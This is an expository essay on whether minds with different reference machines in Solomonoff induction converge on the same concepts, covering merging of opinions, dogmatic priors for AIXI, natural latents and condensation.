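Suppose a factory makes rectangles, and two minds predict their measurements equally well. The first mind's model stores the width w and the height h. The second stores the area A = wh and the ratio r = w/h. Since w = √(Ar) and h = √(A/r), the two models contain the same information, but no single quantity in one determines any single quantity in the other. An engineer looking for "width" in the second model would not find it stored separately.

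The invariance theorem can't determine which model a mind will have, because it only compares lengths. The representation theorem can't determine this either. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, a complete hypothesis in this kind of Bayesian learning is just a probability distribution over observations, with no need for a mechanism behind it. On this definition, the two models of the rectangles are the same hypothesis, and so are *Repeat* and *Flip*.

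An older example comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct qualities such as colours from similarities between experiences alone. His rule was to group experiences together when every pair in the group is similar, and to treat each group as sharing a quality. Goodman found cases where this fails. In one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first experience is green and black, the second black and red, and the third green and red. Each pair has a colour in common, so Carnap's rule puts all three in one group, although no colour occurs in all three. The similarities fit one shared quality and three separate ones equally well, and the tidier answer, a single shared quality, is wrong.

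This objection applies to minds that stop at a program close to the shortest, or whose machines differ a little. All real minds are probably like this, since no computable procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The objection does not apply to two ideal reasoners with the same machine, the same data and the same way of breaking ties between equally short programs, because they would run the same program, with the same parts.

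### The emulation reply

The standard reply to machine dependence is that universal machines can emulate each other. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives this as the reason why people commonly speak of "the" Kolmogorov complexity of a string. The reply applies to models as follows. Let M_U be the simplest model of the data on U, and M_V the simplest on V. As before, U needs a bits to simulate V, and V needs b bits to simulate U. Then

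K_V(M_U) ≤ K_U(M_U) + b ≤ K_U(M_V) + b ≤ K_V(M_V) + a + b.

The first and last steps use the invariance theorem, and the middle one holds because no model that fits the data is simpler on U than M_U. So U's best model is at most a + b bits longer on V than V's own best model, and the same is true with the machines exchanged. A mind on V can run U's model by adding one interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the size of the model.

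A similar limit applies to predictions. Log loss, a common way to score forecasters, adds a penalty of one bit for each halving of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Young shows that the total extra loss from using the Solomonoff prior on U, rather than the prior on another machine, is less than the length of the prefix that lets U run that machine. If the prefix has 1,000 bits, the extra loss stays below 1,000 bits even after a billion observations. But a poor choice of U can make the prefix arbitrarily long.

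This reply does answer the extreme sceptical view that some minds could never express the concepts of others. A mind on G can express "green", but it needs an extra instruction that reverses the bits after t.

A mind can express a concept without using it, as the grue example shows. With the invented lengths above, on the other mind's machine each mind's preferred hypothesis is only 48 bits longer than the best one. The emulation reply is right that each mind can express the other's concept, but one still sorts emeralds by green and the other by grue.

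Many other rivals are that close too. The compact code from the previous section can write any number up to about a million in 41 bits. If the instruction to reverse the bits takes another 7, then there are a million grue hypotheses, one for each possible date, within 48 bits of "all emeralds are green" on U. "Near-best" is therefore a very weak condition. It admits far more hypotheses between real programming languages, where the constants may run to thousands of bits.

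A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that models of nearly equal length must have similar parts. One can describe a string x in two pieces, a program p for its pattern and a string d for the remaining detail, so that U(p, d) = x. The "sophistication" of x is the length of the shortest p among all two-part descriptions whose total length is within c bits of the minimum. It measures how much of the description has to count as pattern. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that a constant increase in c can change sophistication drastically.

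Changing the machine can also alter lengths by a constant, so it might move the line between pattern and detail. The result holds for some strings, and the data that minds encounter may not include them. But the result means that a small difference in total length doesn't guarantee a small difference in structure.

Even a mind that runs another's model may not share its concepts in any useful sense. A phone that emulates an old games console contains all the console's variables, such as the player's score and remaining lives, but the phone's own apps don't use them. Similarly, a mind on V could run U's model through an interpreter and get excellent predictions from it, while still planning and communicating with its own concepts.

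## The case that shared data removes the dependence

The sceptic's argument holds the data fixed. Supporters of Solomonoff's theory usually reply that enough new evidence will cancel any initial advantage a strange machine gives to a strange model, and theorems support this reply.

### A one-time cost

Write Q(x) for the probability that a forecaster Q gives to observations beginning with the string x. Q "dominates" another forecaster P if there is a constant c greater than zero such that

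Q(x) ≥ c · P(x), for every finite string x.

Q may give the data less probability than P does, but never less than c times as much, however much data comes in. The mixture ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x) dominates every hypothesis in it because a sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x). Two Solomonoff priors also dominate each other. If U can run V's programs after a prefix of length a bits, each V program contributes at least 2^(−a) times as much on U as on V, so P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−a) P_V(x).

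Sterkenburg uses dominance to limit a forecaster's regret, which is its total log loss minus a rival's. Adding log losses amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the mixture's total loss on x is −log₂ ξ(x). Its regret relative to hypothesis νᵢ is then

−log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ νᵢ(x) = −log₂ (ξ(x) / νᵢ(x)) ≤ −log₂ wᵢ,

where the last step is dominance. The bound doesn't depend on the length of x, and it holds on every string, whatever process produced it.

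Suppose that two machines each need 500 bits to simulate the other. The total losses of their Solomonoff priors then cannot differ by more than 500 bits. Over the first 500 observations, the difference could be one bit each time, as when one forecaster gives 80% to what happens and the other gives 40%. Over a million observations, it averages at most 0.0005 bits per observation, about the difference between forecasts of 50% and 49.98%.

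Dominance also limits how many wrong predictions a forecaster can make. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) considers a sequence of bits that follows a fixed rule. Whenever a forecaster favours the wrong next bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the whole sequence at least halves. That probability can't fall below c, so the forecaster makes at most −log₂ c mistakes. In the grue example, the all-green sequence took 60 bits on machine G, so if all emeralds are green, a mind that uses G will mispredict at most 60 of them.

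However, the bound doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. If G reverses every bit after the billionth, a mistake could come a billion emeralds from now. Leike points out that the constant for a change of machine can be large, so no guarantee for any finite time holds on every machine.

### Outweighing a 1,000-bit handicap

Bayes' rule is easy to read in bits. For two models A and B and data x,

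log₂ (odds of A over B after x) = log₂ (prior odds) + log₂ (A(x) / B(x)).

The reference machine sets the first term on the right, and the data sets the second. Suppose A describes a coin that lands heads 68.4% of the time, B describes a fair coin, and A is correct. Each head favours A by about 0.45 bits and each tail favours B by about 0.66 bits, so the tosses favour A by an average of 0.1 bits each.

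If the machine gives A a 1,000-bit penalty relative to B, B starts out 2^1,000 times as probable. The two models become equally probable after about 10,000 tosses, plus or minus roughly 500 due to chance. Another hundred tosses make A about a thousand times as probable as B on average, and after a million tosses A's advantage is about 99,000 bits.

So the evidence does eventually outweigh the handicap, but slowly. Within a few hundred tosses, a statistician would notice that this coin is biased. A handicap of 100,000 bits, the top of the range that Bauwens and colleagues suggest for ordinary programming languages, would take a million tosses to cancel. Long-run convergence alone can't explain how babies learn "apple" so quickly, although a baby has already seen a great deal by the time anyone names an apple.

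### Merging of opinions

The regret bound applies to net scores, and two forecasters can have nearly the same net score while disagreeing all the time. If one gives an outcome 80% and the other gives it 40%, and they swap forecasts the next time, their totals are level again if the outcome occurs both times. They could alternate like this forever without violating the bound.

Wrong forecasts increase expected loss, which rules this out in most cases. Suppose the true chance of the next bit being 1 is 50% and a forecaster gives it 60%. Its expected loss is about 0.03 bits higher than with the correct forecast. If a forecaster dominates the true process with a 1,000-bit constant, its total expected extra loss can't exceed 1,000 bits, so the expected number of errors as large as the one in this example is at most about 34,000.

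David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much stronger result in 1962. Let P be the process that generates the data and Q a forecaster's prior. Suppose that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with P-probability 1, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event shrinks to zero as both are conditioned on more data. This is called merging of opinions.

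"Any event" includes claims about the whole infinite future, such as "all ravens are black". Leike uses this example to show that if all ravens are black, a forecaster who has seen only finitely many can still become nearly certain of it.

Absolute continuity requires more than giving every finite string positive probability. One forecaster might be certain that a coin's chance of heads is 1/3, and another that it is 2/3. Both give positive probability to every finite record of tosses, but each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects, and their forecasts will never merge.

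Solomonoff priors don't have this problem, because they dominate every computable process and dominance implies absolute continuity. Leike concludes that they merge with any computable source. Any two of them must therefore merge with each other.

After enough green emeralds, "all emeralds are green" outweighs all the surviving grue hypotheses together, even though there are infinitely many of them. The grue hypotheses that survive n green emeralds are those with dates later than n. Since all the prior weights add up to at most 1, the total prior weight of these survivors goes to zero as n grows, while the prior weight of "all emeralds are green" stays the same. Even a machine that favours a million late dates can't prevent this, because it can't favour all of them.

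### Models that no data can separate

If A and B give the same probability to every observation, A(x)/B(x) is always 1 and their odds never change. *Ellipse* and *Epicycle* therefore keep the odds the reference machine gave them, as long as they predict the data equally well. If their predictions differ only slightly, the odds change slowly. When the data favours one model by a millionth of a bit per observation, it takes a billion observations to offset a 1,000-bit disadvantage.

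A defender can reply that real rival models rarely agree about everything. Two models of a planet that predict the same positions in the sky may predict different speeds or distances. This is a good reply for models whose predictions differ somewhere, but it doesn't help when one mind stores a rectangle's width and height and another stores its area and the ratio of width to height, because those two models agree about every possible measurement.

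Minds with different models may agree in their forecasts long before they agree in anything else. Suppose the change of colour is set for the billionth emerald. Until then, the mind on G gives the grue hypothesis 2^48 times the weight of the green one, but it still expects each new emerald to be green, as a mind on U does. Their forecasts would agree almost perfectly.

Merging is a result about predictive distributions, and models with different internal structures can make the same predictions. It still helps the natural abstraction hypothesis, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions, and merging gives a reason to expect this even if they started with different machines.

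### Sequences on which predictions stay apart

The merging theorem allows exceptions, as long as they have probability zero under the source. Sterkenburg notes that such exceptions exist for any two Solomonoff–Levin predictors (Solomonoff's predictors in the rigorous form Levin gave them): there are always sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Excluding freak sequences, such as a fair coin that lands heads forever, does not always remove these failures. The standard way to exclude them is to require that a sequence be "Martin-Löf random", which means that it passes every computable test of whether it is typical of its source, such as whether heads has the right long-run frequency. Hutter and Muchnik, in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007), proved that some universal predictor fails to converge to the true probabilities on a sequence that passes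 all these tests.

They didn't know whether this problem was limited to a few badly chosen predictors. Lattimore and Hutter later showed that every universal mixture has such a sequence when the source is a fair coin, as *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) recounts. Saarinen shows that failures of this kind also occur with other computable sources that never make either bit nearly certain.

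Saarinen's construction shows how a sequence can be both typical and troublesome. It builds the sequence one bit at a time, using the universal predictor M and the source μ. It appends a 0 if M gives the resulting string no more probability than μ does, and a 1 otherwise. The two possible extensions share M's probability for the current string, so if M gives one of them more than μ does, it must give the other less. M therefore never gives the string more probability than μ does, which by a criterion of Levin's guarantees that the sequence is Martin-Löf random.

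It seems to me that we can ignore a set of sequences with probability zero for any given pair of machines, and the same reasoning extends beyond a single pair.

When a computable source generates the data, any two Solomonoff priors eventually merge with probability 1. There are only countably many universal machines, so with probability 1 all the priors eventually merge with one another on the same data.

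They don't all merge at the same speed, though. For any amount of data, some machine still gives enormous weight to a hypothesis that fits all of it but fails on the next observation. So merging also depends on whether we choose the machines before or after the data.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, prove a more positive result about single sequences, but it covers only computable priors, and the Solomonoff priors are not computable. They count a second prior as close to the first if someone who holds the first expects its forecasts to beat the second's by only a limited number of bits, however long the data runs. They show that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for a computable prior exactly when the prior's next-step forecasts on that sequence merge with those of every computable prior close to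 it. Huttegger and his co-authors stress that closeness is a substantive condition, because it requires the priors to share some basic modelling assumptions.

The argument also assumes that the source is computable, an assumption Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. Prediction can still work when this assumption fails. Leike gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. A Solomonoff prior doesn't merge with this source in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, but its errors about the next few tosses still average out to zero.

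### Neth's dilemma

No real mind can compute a Solomonoff prior. Supporters usually answer that real minds can approximate one, and they answer the worry about machine dependence by pointing to convergence in the limit. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because computable approximations need not converge. Sterkenburg agrees and adds that any computable approximation must lose the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive.

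The reason goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor, given the bits so far, assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the next bit being 0, we write a 0. Otherwise we write a 1. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the whole infinite sequence is zero.

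Two simple predictors can disagree more as they receive more of the same data. *Fair* gives every bit a 50% chance of being 0, regardless of earlier bits. Putnam's recipe, applied to *Fair*, produces an endless row of zeros. *Split* puts half its weight on *Fair* and half on the hypothesis of endless zeros. After ten zeros, *Split* gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for endless zeros over *Fair*, while *Fair* still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 0 and endless zeros no chance. As the zeros continue, their disagreement about whether the row will ever end approaches the maximum possible.

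Putnam's recipe works on every computable predictor, including ones far more sophisticated than *Fair*, which never learns anything. Another computable predictor can always put some weight on the sequence that the first one rules out. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so a better theorem could not simply drop the assumption. If a forecaster gives an event probability zero, no data to which it gave positive probability can ever raise the event's probability.

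One solution is to admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. All of them would then rule out some of the same computable sequences, which defeats the purpose for someone who wants a universal method of prediction. A defender of natural abstractions can accept this more easily, because the hypothesis requires only real minds to agree. But their agreement would then depend on shared assumptions as well as shared data.

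Another possible reply is that an agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. But a computable prior could describe the behaviour of a brain or a computer just as well, so it is hard to see what would make the uncomputable prior the real one.

A more promising option is the "speed prior" discussed by Leike, which is computable and penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. For any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, the speed prior's errors about the next few observations average out to zero. Two minds with speed priors on different machines should then agree on nearly all their short-term forecasts, provided that both machines run programs reasonably efficiently. The dilemma therefore shows that agreement between computable minds depends on what kind of world they are in and which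 possibilities they have ruled out, not that they will disagree.

### Agents that choose their own observations

The argument so far covers only minds that observe. Real minds also act, and their actions affect what they see. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this makes the choice of machine much more dangerous.

They study AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which extends Solomonoff's theory to action. AIXI has a universal mixture over computable environments, and it picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they like:

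1. Choose a computable policy, such as "never leave the room", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment called *Hell*. As long as the agent follows the policy, *Hell* produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ would. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Choose a small number ε and form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on *Hell* and ε/2 on ξ. This is still a universal mixture, since it gives every computable environment some weight.
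4. Let AIXI act on the new mixture.

With ε = 0.01, *Hell* has about 99% of the total weight. All other environments together have only about 1%, so deviating from the policy is worth at most 0.0099, even if every one of them gives a perfect reward. The agent stays in the room if it expects staying to be worth more than 0.01.

The agent also never finds out that it was wrong. While it follows the policy, *Hell* and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so *Hell* keeps its 99% forever. This is like the case of two models that no data can separate, except that here the cause is the agent's own choices. One step outside the room would tell the models apart, but the agent won't take it. Even reports from others who went outside safely wouldn't help, since *Hell* makes those reports exactly as likely as ξ does.

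The policy can be worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each correctly predicted bit but follows a policy that gets only every third bit right. The problem disappears if the agent cares only about its next reward, because no threat about the distant future can then deter it.

The trick also works when the two machines are close. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary one using 7 extra bits of program. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the description lengths of the policy and the ordinary machine, so it can be modest if both are simple. A difference of a few bits adds a few bits to a passive forecaster's log loss, but it can determine everything an agent ever does. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem.

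More exploration would help. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike proves that such an agent eventually does about as well as the best policy. But Leike and Hutter note that one agent designed to explore enough must take actions to which it assigns a high probability of extreme harm. Exploring is less of a problem in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes.

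The result undermines the assumption that agents in the same world share data, because two agents with different dogmas may collect different observations for as long as they exist. This alone does not contradict the natural abstraction hypothesis, which already allows an island tribe to have no concept of snow. A harder case for the hypothesis is a dogmatic agent and an ordinary one that both stay in the room. They see the same things, make the same forecasts about them, and may well share the concepts of a wall and a door. But they disagree completely about what would happen if they opened the door, and no further data from inside the room will change that.

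Leike and Hutter chose their prior to make the agent get stuck, so their result doesn't measure how often realistic agents get stuck. The agent in the room still learns to predict the consequences of what it does. Its concepts of the things it deals with every day could be ordinary, even while its beliefs about everything it avoids remain as its reference machine first set them.

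## The case that convergence does not rest on simplicity

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. They prove, without using program length, that one kind of latent in Alice's model is a function of the latent in Bob's model, for a wide range of latents Bob might use. Where the theorem's conditions hold, Alice and Bob can have different simplest models without having different concepts, even if their reference machines differ greatly.

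### Mediation, redundancy and the theorem

The theorem requires at least two observables, X₁ and X₂. They could be the states of two distant chunks of a gas, or two photographs of the same room. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about these observables but may disagree about everything else.

A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ].

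The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about one roll from another. A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable is enough on its own to work out the latent's value:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

In a picture of a bike, for instance, the bike's colour is redundant across small patches of the frame, since any one patch shows it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature nearly satisfies them for the gas, because we can measure it in either chunk, and at a given temperature the detailed state of one chunk carries almost no information about the other.

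The central result is that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but the exact case also has a short proof in words:

1. Let Λ be a mediating latent and Λ′ a redundant one, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value of Λ. Now X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are the same quantity, Λ′, and a quantity that is independent of itself can't vary.
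4. So Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediating latent Bob uses will determine it. If Bob's latent is also natural, the same argument applies in reverse, so each latent determines the other.

Natural latents are also the only ones that give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob might choose, it therefore has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This argument assumes that Alice's latent mediates too. Otherwise she could pick a constant, which is a function of any latent but doesn't explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

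This makes the dispute between *Ellipse* and *Epicycle* look less serious. Suppose neither mind knows the planet's exact orbit. One describes it by the size and shape of an ellipse, the other by the sizes and speeds of two circles, and both make the same predictions about two decades of observations. Either decade is enough to work out the numbers in either description, as long as no two settings of the circles produce the same path. Once we know the orbit, the measurement errors in one decade are independent of those in the other. Both sets of numbers are then natural latents, at least approximately, so each is a function of the other. The two reference machines still rank the models in opposite orders, but the minds can translate between them as they would between miles and kilometres.

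### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real latents rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors ruined it. We can measure the errors in bits. H(Y | X) is the entropy of Y given X, the average number of bits we still need to specify Y when we know X. I(Y; X) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that X reveals about Y. The mediation error ε_med is the information X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other when we know Λ, and the redundancy error ε_red is the most uncertainty that either observable leaves about Λ′. Then

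H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

For two observables, the proof takes four lines:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)
≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) + ε_red
= I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) + ε_red
≤ ε_med + ε_red + ε_red.

The second line uses the fact that X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, and the last line uses the same bound for X₂. The two redundancy errors don't have to be equal, so if one observable determines Λ′ exactly, its term is zero.

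A coin example shows how large the errors are. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only roughly, because each half gives only an estimate of the bias. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the share of heads in either half has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two percentage points, so the halves might give estimates of 69% and 72%.

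No finite run of flips can determine every decimal place of the bias, so we need a coarser latent. Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first half. The first half determines Λ′ exactly. The second half nearly always determines it too, unless the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty that remains given the second half is about 0.08 bits. By the theorem, someone who knew the coin's true bias would therefore have at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. For two batches of 1,000 flips, Wentworth and Lorell calculate a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. The general formula then gives a bound of 0.12 bits, and tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers it to 0.058 bits.

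The redundancy error is larger for finer concepts. If we sort the share of heads in the first half into ten bands of equal width, the second half might indicate the wrong band near any of the nine boundaries. The same method then gives a redundancy error of roughly 0.6 bits, out of the 3.3 bits it takes to name a band.

Dividing the flips into halves also matters. If each flip were its own observable, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip gives almost no information about the bias. The proven bounds also get worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large chunks.

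### Condensation

A natural latent contains everything the observables share, but doesn't specify how to divide it into variables. For two photographs of the same rectangle, width and height together are a natural latent, and so are area and aspect ratio together. The theorem guarantees that we can translate between the two pairs, but not between individual variables in them.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) is about these parts. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and the only aim is to fetch as little text as possible in total. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so differential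 equations should have their own notebook, tagged with both subjects. If each subject's notebook contained its own copy, a clerk would have to fetch the same material twice for anyone who asked about both.

In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are latents. Λ_S is the latent whose tags are the set S. For a set of questions A, the conditioned score is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_S | every Λ_T whose tags include all of S and more),

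summed over every S that has a tag in common with A. The score is conditioned because the clerk always fetches the more widely tagged notebooks along with the narrower ones, so a narrow notebook can rely on what they contain. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set of questions.

In a clustering example, suppose 36 points lie on a plane in four clusters of nine, the clusters form two groups of two, and everyone knows which point belongs to which cluster. Suppose also, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic simple, that it takes 4 bits to place a group, 3 more to place a cluster within its group, and 3 more to place a point within its cluster. One point then contains 10 bits of information, and all 36 together contain 2 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 36 × 3 = 128 bits. The table compares four ways to organise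 the points.

| Organisation | Bits fetched for the first point | Bits fetched for the last point | Bits fetched for all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, clusters and points in separate notebooks | 10 | 10 | 128 |
| Each point in full in its own notebook | 10 | 10 | 360 |
| A chain, where each point builds on all earlier ones | 10 | 128 | 128 |
| Everything compressed into one block | 128 | 128 | 128 |

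Only the first organisation minimises the length of code needed to answer each question. The single block does equally well on total length, which is what Kolmogorov complexity measures. Demski argues that the shortest program for some data may be unreadable, and that condensation adds a reason to keep the description in separate, usable parts.

Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when any single question among a latent's tags determines that latent and the latents depend on one another only through those with wider tags. In the invented example, any point determines the position of its cluster and its group. Real clusters are fuzzier, so one point locates the centre of its cluster only approximately, and the score is a little above the minimum.

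He also proves an agreement theorem for two minds that each have a perfect condensation of the same questions. If we bundle a latent in one model with every latent that has wider tags, this bundle and the matching bundle in the other model determine each other. For example, one mind might store a cluster's absolute position while the other stores its distance and direction from the middle of the group. These latents differ, but each gives the same information when combined with the position of the group's middle.

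Natural latents are a special case of condensation. If a natural latent Λ goes in a notebook tagged with both X₁ and X₂, and X₁ and X₂ each get a notebook of their own, the score for X₁ alone is H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ). This equals H(X₁) + H(Λ | X₁), so the score exceeds the minimum, H(X₁), by the redundancy error, H(Λ | X₁). The excess for both observables together is at most ε_med + ε_red. If both errors are zero, the condensation is perfect, and by the agreement theorem two natural latents determine each other. Condensation can also handle many overlapping latents at once, which a single natural latent can't.

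It can also settle the rectangle case for some sets of questions. If some questions depend only on the width (will it fit through a slot?) and others only on the height, a good condensation has to store width and height separately, because answering any of these questions from area and ratio would require both. If every question depends on both width and height, there is no reason to prefer either pair.

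The theory has limits. According to *Condensation*, some data has no perfect or even nearly perfect condensation, and the score does not include the amount of computation required. Demski also finds it hard to justify the rules for fetching notebooks except by the results they produce.

The approximate agreement results are still developing. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes conditions under which two good condensations should match latent by latent. One condition is that latents in the same model have clearly different sets of tags. Without this, each latent in one model still corresponds to a small set of latents in the other. His example is a random walk that two people summarise by noting the walker's position at certain times, first near the middle and then at ever finer intervals. If they choose different times, none of their latents match exactly,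 but each person can predict any of the other's fairly well from a few of their own. This convergence is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests, though it may be enough for translation.

### Where a prior can come back in

Neither theorem mentions a reference machine, but both have conditions that a mind's prior could affect:

- The two minds must reach the same predictions.
- They must divide the world into the same observables or questions.
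- A natural latent must exist for those observables.
- The minds must use it, or at least use something from which one can extract it.

Merging of opinions gives some reason to expect the first condition to hold in the long run, but at any given time two minds will agree only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not for errors in this agreement.

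### A million-bit disagreement from a tiny mixture

Wentworth and Lorell had already shown how much this can matter in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, a million random bits, X₁, go into a communication channel, and a million bits, X₂, come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so X₂ = X₁. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and X₂ is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50).

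The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two forecasters, is the number of bits of evidence that one expects in favour of their own forecast over the other's. Here it is about 50 bits in each direction, which is tiny compared with a million.

Alice can use the message X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly, and X₂ determines it unless the channel is broken, which is so unlikely that the redundancy error is only about 2^(−50) × 1,000,000, or roughly a billionth of a bit. Bob can use an empty latent, a constant, which is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of about the same size. Both latents are therefore almost perfectly natural, but they differ by a million bits. We can make this gap as large as we like relative to the divergence, because each extra bit of divergence leaves room for a channel about twice as wide.

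A change of reference machine could easily cause this disagreement. Alice's odds that the channel works are about 2^50 to 1, and Bob's are the reverse, so their priors differ by 100 bits. That is much smaller than the constants between ordinary programming languages, which Bauwens and colleagues put at 10,000 bits or more.

Shared data would help quickly if the channel stayed in the same condition. Once Bob had seen a hundred bits come out correctly, he would be as confident in the channel as Alice was at the start. The counterexample is therefore most worrying for things that neither mind has observed yet or ever will.

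Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this lack of robustness is a flaw. One noted that a short paper with a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, even though the paper contains very little information compared with a brain. On this view, Alice and Bob have different concepts because they believe they live in very different worlds. Another suggestion was that a realistic mind would keep separate latents for the working and the broken channel, plus a probability for each.

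A new latent, defined as the message if X₁ and X₂ match and as a blank if they don't, supports that suggestion. Alice expects it to contain the message almost every time and Bob expects a blank almost every time, but it is nearly natural for both. Even for someone who thinks the channel has a 50% chance of working, X₁ leaves only one bit of uncertainty about this latent, namely whether the message got through. So Alice and Bob do have a natural latent in common, although the counterexample proves that they may not choose it.

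*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* similarly proposes building each mind's latent by redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two latents still differ by about a million bits in information content, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the observables. A July 2024 addition to the post proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, and the post rates it as mediocre.

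A follow-up, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024), starts with a mixture of several distributions. If a latent is approximately natural for the mixture and stays so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural for each distribution separately. Two minds with different priors can use this as a test, because a concept that passes doesn't depend on whose weights are right. In the channel example, Alice's message and Bob's empty latent both fail badly at equal weights, while the latent that can be blank passes to within one bit.

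None of this restores the desired theorem that nearly equal predictions always give nearly equal natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell still list this gap as a weakness in the discussion under the online version of their 2025 paper, although a version of the theory for shortest programs avoids it.

### Different observables, different latents

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to split their observations into X₁ and X₂. The natural latent can depend on that split. Suppose the working channel never makes a mistake. If one engineer records the million-bit message that went in and the message that came out, the natural latent is the whole message. A second engineer could record the message that went in and a list of transmission errors. Both logs contain the same information and allow identical predictions, but the list of errors is always empty, so the second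 engineer's two observables have nothing in common and the natural latent is empty too.

Physics may impose a similar division on any mind that lives in the world, because X₁ and X₂ usually sit at different places or times, and so do bodies and sensors. To write the second engineer's list of errors, for example, someone would have to combine information from both ends of the channel. This is the best reply to a sceptic, who could say that the reference machine determines which log a mind keeps, since each log makes some things quick to describe and others slow. The reply is plausible for chunks of gas or parts of a tree. It is less clear for a mind that gets its observations from a database, or for subjects like economics, where the facts have no obvious location.

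Condensation makes this choice more explicit. Demski notes that splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and prefers to treat the given variables as questions of interest. But then two minds with different interests have different inputs to the theorem, so it gives no reason to expect them to agree. Demski also reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and is looking for common ground between minds rather than one correct way to represent the world.

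### Worlds without natural latents

For some predictive distributions, there is no useful natural latent to share. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent once we know that common value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows that a little noise can eliminate an exact latent. If X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it, the shared bit is an exact natural latent. If a fresh coin flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two observables still share 0.955 bits of information, but only constant functions of them are certain to agree, so no useful exact natural latent exists.

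X₁ is still an approximate natural latent, because it mediates exactly and X₂ leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. A little noise therefore does not do much harm in this example, and the theory can't require exactness anyway.

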